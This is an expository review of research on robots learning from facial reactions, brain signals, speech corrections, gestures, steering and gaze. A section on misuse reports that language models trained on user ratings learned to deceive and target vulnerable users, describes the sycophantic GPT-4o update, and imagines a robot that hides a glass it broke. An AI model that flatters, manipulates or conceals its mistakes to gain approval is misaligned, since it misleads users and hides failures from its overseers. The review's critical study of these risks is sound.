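Other researchers had already used facial expressions to train agents, but they had usually asked people to teach that way. In *Facial feedback for reinforcement learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied 561 people training an agent to play a version of the video game *Mario*. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns from a trainer's evaluations. A model predicted trainers' positive and negative feedback from their expressions more accurately when they were told to use their faces and when the training was competitive. This suggests that deliberate expressions are easier to read, but making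 them takes effort that EMPATHIC is meant to spare people.

Kate Candon of Yale University started a PhD hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, partly because a labmate was working on EMPATHIC. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a woman who looked confused and upset while playing *Space Invaders* with an artificial teammate. The woman had just lost her first life in the game, but her reaction looked like a complaint about the teammate. EMPATHIC's mapping couldn't distinguish the two because it uses no information about the task, which is also what lets it transfer to other tasks.

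That study, reported in full in Candon's *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), tested whether faces could help predict which of two teammate behaviours 194 players preferred. The measure was the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most popular answer scored 0.25. The best model scored 0.50 from survey answers alone, 0.56 with facial and head data added, and 0.60 with information about the game as well. The facial data helped, but players' survey answers about the teammate were still the most informative source.

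Candon's REACT database, which Qiping Zhang of the EMPATHIC project helped to build, contains recordings of 72 people playing a game with a robot and 40 people posing for a robot photographer. Unlike the people in the EMPATHIC recordings, who only watched, these participants took part themselves and rated the robot. They became less expressive over time. In the game, facial activity while the robot was on the player's side of the screen was significantly lower in the last two rounds than in the middle two, but the decline with the photographer was slight. A model that ignores this decline could misclassify boredom as indifference to the robot's mistakes.

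Reactions are even messier outside the laboratory. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled while the robot was working normally in 62% of the interactions. Grimacing and stepping in to help the robot were more informative. People grimaced at 21% of errors and stepped in at 44%, and did neither at any other time.

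In the hallway, the first reaction to an error came an average of 19 seconds after the error became visible, with wide variation. In the EMPATHIC recordings, reactions clustered within a few seconds of an event. A window that short would miss many of the hallway reactions, since friends and phones could distract people there. Cui and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that people in everyday settings often don't watch the agent as closely as their observers did.

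Robots can also learn from brain activity instead of facial reactions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm used decoded brain signals to learn to move objects around obstacles, and did about as well as with a detailed hand-written reward. The user doesn't have to respond deliberately but does have to wear a sensor.

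Candon has since combined implicit feedback with ratings. In a 2026 experiment, 21 people made pizzas with a robot that passed them ingredients. The implicit feedback was what they did with the ingredients, not their facial reactions, and they could also press a button to praise or criticize the robot. The average error in the estimated preferences was 0.85 with both signals, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but the overall difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). A robot acting on the estimates would also have gone against the person's preferences slightly more often with both signals than with actions alone.

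### Misuse and the incentive to please

Cui and colleagues warned of three risks. A mapping may work poorly for groups that are missing from its training data, which is a concern when that data comes from 17 people aged 18 to 28. Companies or campaigns could record reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and use them to infer beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. People who know that a robot adapts to their faces could fake reactions to manipulate it, which could harm others if the robot works somewhere like a hospital.

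An agent rewarded for good reactions might also learn to manipulate the person into giving them, without doing the task well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that language models trained on simulated user ratings reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

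A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

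People don't necessarily reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses. People more often chose the more agreeable response, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference arose where agreeing was appropriate. In the troubling cases, where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the result depended on who was choosing and how. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators sampled from five countries for another dataset favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

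A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment of a response, and a developer can use it directly as reward. The facial reactions in EMPATHIC were not deliberate judgments, and in the live test the software used them only as evidence about which of six reward functions was right. The vehicle then pursued the reward the software had inferred. It received no reward for a smile, and because the mapping had been learned from events of known value, a smile did not automatically count as approval. The best available reply to the objection is that an agent that uses reactions to infer what a person values has less reason to chase them than one that treats them as its goal.

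The reply covers only one way of using the framework. Cui and colleagues also allow an agent to improve its policy directly from the mapping's output, and that agent would have the same incentive as a chatbot trained on ratings. Inference can also go wrong if the agent can change the person's expression in some other way. Robotaxi could only drive, but the robot photographer in REACT tells jokes, and a smile after a joke is no evidence that the photograph will be good.

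Reactions are also short-term feedback, and they depend on what the person notices. A robot that breaks a glass in front of its owner gets a frown, but it gets no reaction if it breaks the glass while nobody is there and hides the pieces. Someone who distrusts a rating system can choose not to give ratings, but to withhold feedback from a face-reading robot at home, they would have to control their expression or cover the camera.

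## Instructing robots by word, gesture and gaze, 2022 to 2026

A robot can learn from a frown that something went wrong, but not what it should do instead. People usually communicate that by speaking, pointing or showing an example. Cui's systems of 2018 to 2020 couldn't use such instructions. They only learned how much to value features or events that the researchers had already defined. To follow "open the microwave", a robot has to know what a microwave is and what an open one looks like. Foundation models had learned much of this from the internet, and from 2022 Cui and others used them to interpret instructions directly. Robots could then handle far more varied requests, but most of the new systems no longer kept a probability for each thing the person might want.

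### Showing the robot a picture of the goal

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) let the user specify a goal with an internet photo, a sketch or a short phrase. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no extra training for the task. Robots could already work towards a picture of a goal, but the picture had to show the robot's own surroundings, so someone usually had to do the task first and photograph the result.

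Their framework, ZeST, uses a pretrained model to convert each image into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar images. One of the models, CLIP, can also embed text. The user supplies pictures of the object before and after the task, $G_0$ and $G_f$, and the robot's camera supplies its starting view $X_0$ and current view $X_t$. Writing $\psi$ for the embedding, the best-performing score for images was

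$$\text{score}=\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\ \psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

The score is 1 when the robot's scene has changed in the same direction as the user's pictures, and 0 when the two changes are unrelated. Comparing changes should cancel out many differences between two kitchens, such as the colour of the microwave.

In the main test, a simulated robot had already attempted kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave and turning a stove knob. ZeST ranked the recorded camera frames by score, and the researchers measured how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved. These are the results with CLIP:

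| How the user gives the goal | Recordings of one task | Recordings of all tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Internet photo | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawing | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0% |

On recordings of one task, where random choice would have scored 11.4%, text goals were useless, even though they are the easiest kind to give. Internet photos worked much better, scoring nearly 14 times as high as chance on the mixed recordings.

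Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward for training a policy on a fixed set of recordings. The policy earned 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for one that only imitated the recordings. That result depended on selecting goal images with high similarity, which an ordinary user might not manage. The choice of model also matters. In the easier version of a test on real videos of people opening things, CLIP scored 47%, while two models trained only on images scored about 90%.

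The score is sensitive to the camera angle, and the researchers often had to remove the robot's arm from view because it hid the object. ZeST also can't handle goals defined by position, such as the vase in the centre of the table, because moving a vase hardly changes how it looks. In furniture assembly, the scores didn't show clearly when each step was complete.

ZeST replaces the probabilities over reward functions with this single similarity score. A low score may mean that the microwave is still shut or that something is blocking the camera, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The robot has no measure of its own uncertainty and no way to ask a person which is true. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people find it easy to give goals as pictures.

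### Correcting a robot while it moves

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built LILAC, which lets people correct a robot by speaking while it moves. This helps when the robot understands its goal but makes a small error, such as missing a drawer knob by a centimetre. LILAC is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and the robot's software divide control. The approach grew out of work on assistive arms for people with limited mobility. A wheelchair joystick has two axes, but a robot's gripper can move along three axes and rotate about three, so users normally have to keep switching modes to control them all.

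LILAC changes what the joystick does to suit the task:

$$a = B(s,\ell)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the joystick's position (two numbers), $a$ is the gripper's movement (six numbers), and $B$ is a 6×2 matrix that a neural network computes from the state $s$ and the user's latest utterance $\ell$. Each column of $B$ is the movement that one joystick axis produces. After the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down moves the gripper to the book, and pushing it in another direction later carries the book to the shelf. If the book arrives crooked, the user says "tilt down a little bit". The network then computes a new $B$ that makes the joystick tilt the gripper. Pressing a button ends the correction and restores the earlier controls.

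The words determine which movements are available, and the person decides whether and how far to move the robot. When the joystick is at rest, $z$ is zero, so $a$ is also zero and the robot stays still.

The network learned from 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of demonstrated corrections. To get more use from this small dataset, the system uses the language model GPT-3 to classify whether an utterance depends on the surroundings, as "towards the blue marker" does. When an utterance doesn't, such as "tilt down", the network ignores the scene and can reuse one demonstration of that correction anywhere.

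Twelve university students each tried three of five desk tasks, which included shelving a book with a few millimetres of clearance. They used a policy that carried out the instruction by itself, an earlier shared-control system called LILA that doesn't accept corrections, and LILAC. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, with a statistically significant lead in grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task. Participants also rated it significantly higher on six of seven measures. The comparison with LILA is more informative, because fully autonomous policies usually need thousands of demonstrations and the one tested here had the same small dataset as the other systems.

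Some participants soon stopped using the controls for the main task and did most of it through corrections, moving the gripper along one axis at a time. LILAC gave them little help when they worked this way. It also processes each utterance in isolation, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". "Rotate" is ambiguous too, since some people mean it from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

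LILAC matches each utterance to the closest phrase in its training data and produces one set of controls. It keeps no probabilities over what the person might mean, so the person has to notice when the arm goes the wrong way.

LILAC doesn't learn from the corrections it receives, so the user may have to repeat them on the next task. Zha, Cui and colleagues addressed this with DROC in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), presented at a robotics conference in 2024. A language model, GPT-4, decides whether a correction concerns the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). It changes the plan or the robot's code, then saves a lesson for later. DROC retrieves lessons by comparing the wording of the task and the appearance of the object, because a grasp that works on a horizontal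 handle may fail on a knob.

In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes the robot's code and treats each correction as a new instruction. Three of the authors gave the movement corrections, so the test doesn't show how well DROC works with people who give vaguer or less consistent corrections.

DROC stores what it learns as plain statements, such as that the user prefers milk to Coke. It attaches no confidence to these statements, so it could treat a one-time choice as a general rule. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a single remark would only shift the probabilities, and later choices could outweigh it.

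### Pointing at things that are hard to name

Earlier systems mostly gave each gesture a fixed meaning, but pointing at a cup can mean "pick this up" or "pour into this". GIRAF, which Lin, Cui and colleagues (2023) describe in *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models*, interprets gestures together with speech. Suppose a user points at a screwdriver and says "give me that tool":

1. Speech recognition converts the words to text and records when the user said each one. A classifier labels the hand shape at that moment as pointing.
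2. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the words and the gesture label and writes a short program from ready-made functions for finding, grasping and handing over objects.
3. The language model filters the objects in view, keeping those that could count as a "tool".
4. The software extends a ray from the user's index finger and chooses the remaining object closest to it.

Eleven people used GIRAF and a speech-only version of Code as Policies to ask a robot arm to open particular drawers in a cabinet of 64 and fetch tools with specialized names. GIRAF's success rate was more than 70% higher, and people found communicating with it significantly easier. Lin and colleagues designed these tasks to highlight the benefits of gestures, so GIRAF's advantage would probably be smaller for a request like "pass me the mug".

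They also wrote 36 scenarios with a wider range of gestures, such as a hammering motion with the words "give me the tool that does this". The language model found the correct plan for 81% of them. It received the name of each gesture as text, so this tested interpretation, not recognition. When it instead received a description of the hand's shape and movement, it failed on every conventional gesture, such as a thumbs-up.

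Ambiguous pointing is a problem for GIRAF because its fourth step always returns an object. If the ray passes 2.0 centimetres from one drawer and 2.1 centimetres from its neighbour, GIRAF picks the nearer one and keeps no record that the two were nearly tied. An earlier Bayesian filter for speech and gestures, which Lin and colleagues cite, can keep both drawers as candidates until more evidence arrives.

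GIRAF makes up for this by having the robot check with the user before it picks anything up. The robot points its gripper at the object it has chosen and asks whether that is the right one. If the user says no, it apologizes and stops. This catches many errors, but the robot asks even when the choice is obvious. A robot that measured its uncertainty could ask only when it was unsure.

On average, GIRAF picked the wrong target 0.2 times per instruction. One participant asked for the drawer "on the second row and second column" while pointing vaguely toward it. The description was precise, but GIRAF used the pointing direction to choose between drawers. People who did this learned to point more accurately after a few tries, so part of the improvement came from users adapting to the robot. Mistakes in the third step are harder for the user to fix. If the vision model mislabels the screwdriver,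 the filter removes it and the robot chooses something else, however well the person points.

More recent work feeds gestures into vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the hand's skeleton and a ray from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and adds a written description of the gesture.

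### Inferring intent from steering and gaze

People also reveal what they want by how they steer a robot. Someone moving a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot almost certainly wants the pot, even if the laptop is closer. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Casper*, used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to make this kind of inference. While the user steers, the model lists plausible next tasks in the background and picks the one that best fits the recent movement. Casper makes this prediction $K$ times in parallel and offers help only if at least $\eta$ of the answers agree:

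$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat z_k=\hat z_{\text{mode}}\right]\ \geq\ \eta$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the $k$th prediction and $\hat z_{\text{mode}}$ is the most common one. The robot then announces its suggestion and takes over only if the user confirms it with a key press.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper for tasks such as fetching a toy and carrying it through a door to another table. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when steering the robot entirely by hand. A system that inferred the target by Bayesian methods succeeded 45.0% of the time, even though it received Casper's predictions of which skill the user wanted.

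This result is weak evidence against using probabilities. The Bayesian system judged targets by their distance from the gripper and had no information about where pasta belongs. In a separate test on recorded steering, it tried to pour the pasta into a box of sweetener. A second version used the noisily rational model of the person from Cui's earlier work and did about as well on average. Both versions lacked common sense, which a foundation model could in principle supply to a Bayesian method.

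Casper judges whether it is unsure by checking whether several runs of one model agree, and removing this check increased its share of wrong predictions. But the runs can share a mistake, so their agreement isn't a probability of being right. Liu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability.

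In *Intent at a Glance*, Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) infer intent from gaze alone. Their system, GAMMA, which first appeared at a 2025 workshop, tracks the user's eyes with smart glasses. When the user looks at one place for two seconds, GAMMA marks it with a numbered dot on the robot's camera image. A vision-language model then works out the task. If the user looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot should open the microwave before it picks up the milk. The best model identified the intent in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 more varied ones.

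Six college students compared GAMMA with a panel of gaze-operated on-screen buttons. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time, yet four of the six preferred the panel. The panel gave them direct control, so they could recover from mistakes as they went, whereas GAMMA often needed a second attempt after a bad grasp. GAMMA settles on one interpretation without estimating its confidence, which leaves the user few chances to intervene. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a design in which gaze instead guides the robot continuously while it moves.

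### When help gets in the way of learning

In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, including Cui, designed PSN, a form of shared autonomy that takes the user's learning into account. They wanted to prevent *skill atrophy*, the gradual loss of ability in people who rely on automated help. For example, a car that corrects every steering error can give a student driver a fast lap on a racetrack, but the student may take credit for the car's corrections and learn little.

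Ordinary shared autonomy blends an expert's control with the student's, giving the expert a share $\alpha$. PSN also estimates how much a student could learn in each state $s$:

$$\phi(s)\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}\left[R\mid s,\text{assisted}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid s,\text{unassisted}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that students earn 95 on a straight without help and 97 with it, but 40 and 80 on a tight bend. The bend has far more to teach them. PSN rescales $\phi$ to lie between 0 and 1, compares a few possible routes, and steers towards the one with the best combination of task reward and average learnability. It also reduces the expert's share to $\alpha(1-\phi)$ where there is more to learn. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\phi$ is 0.75, the expert's share falls to 0.2, and students can see the results of their own driving.

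The estimate is meant to be low where a task is too hard, on the assumption that students would do badly there even with help. But if the expert is good enough to succeed almost anywhere, the gap between expert and student is largest where the student is weakest. PSN could then rate a state that is far too hard as ideal for teaching.

Srivastava and colleagues tested PSN on 60 people in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parallel parking. Each person drove alone before and after practising with PSN, with ordinary blended control (an expert share of 0.8), or without help.

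In racing, lap times improved about five times as much after PSN as after blended control. Practice without help improved them significantly more than PSN did, but with about twice as many collisions. PSN made driving smoother and closer to an expert's. In parking, PSN's advantage was clear mainly when the car started from an unfamiliar angle, where it produced more than seven times the improvement of blended control. Blended control was the safest way to practise parking.

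Each group had only ten people, and sessions lasted about an hour. The participants were learning a new task, so the study shows that ordinary assistance can slow learning. It didn't measure whether people lose skills they already have.

Even so, the racing result shows that a person's immediate intent can conflict with their longer-term interest. A robot that inferred only the wish for a fast lap would give as much help as possible, and the student would be slower once the help ended. Better inference from the student's driving wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the way someone takes a bend reveals little about how much they care about driving well later.

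PSN doesn't infer that preference either. It takes the task reward as given, and the researchers weighted reward and learning equally. In the human studies, its learnability estimates came from other novices and stayed fixed. It doesn't measure how uncertain those estimates are for a particular driver, or whether the person wants to learn at all. A racing student presumably does, but someone who uses a robot arm because they can't move their own may only want help getting a drink.
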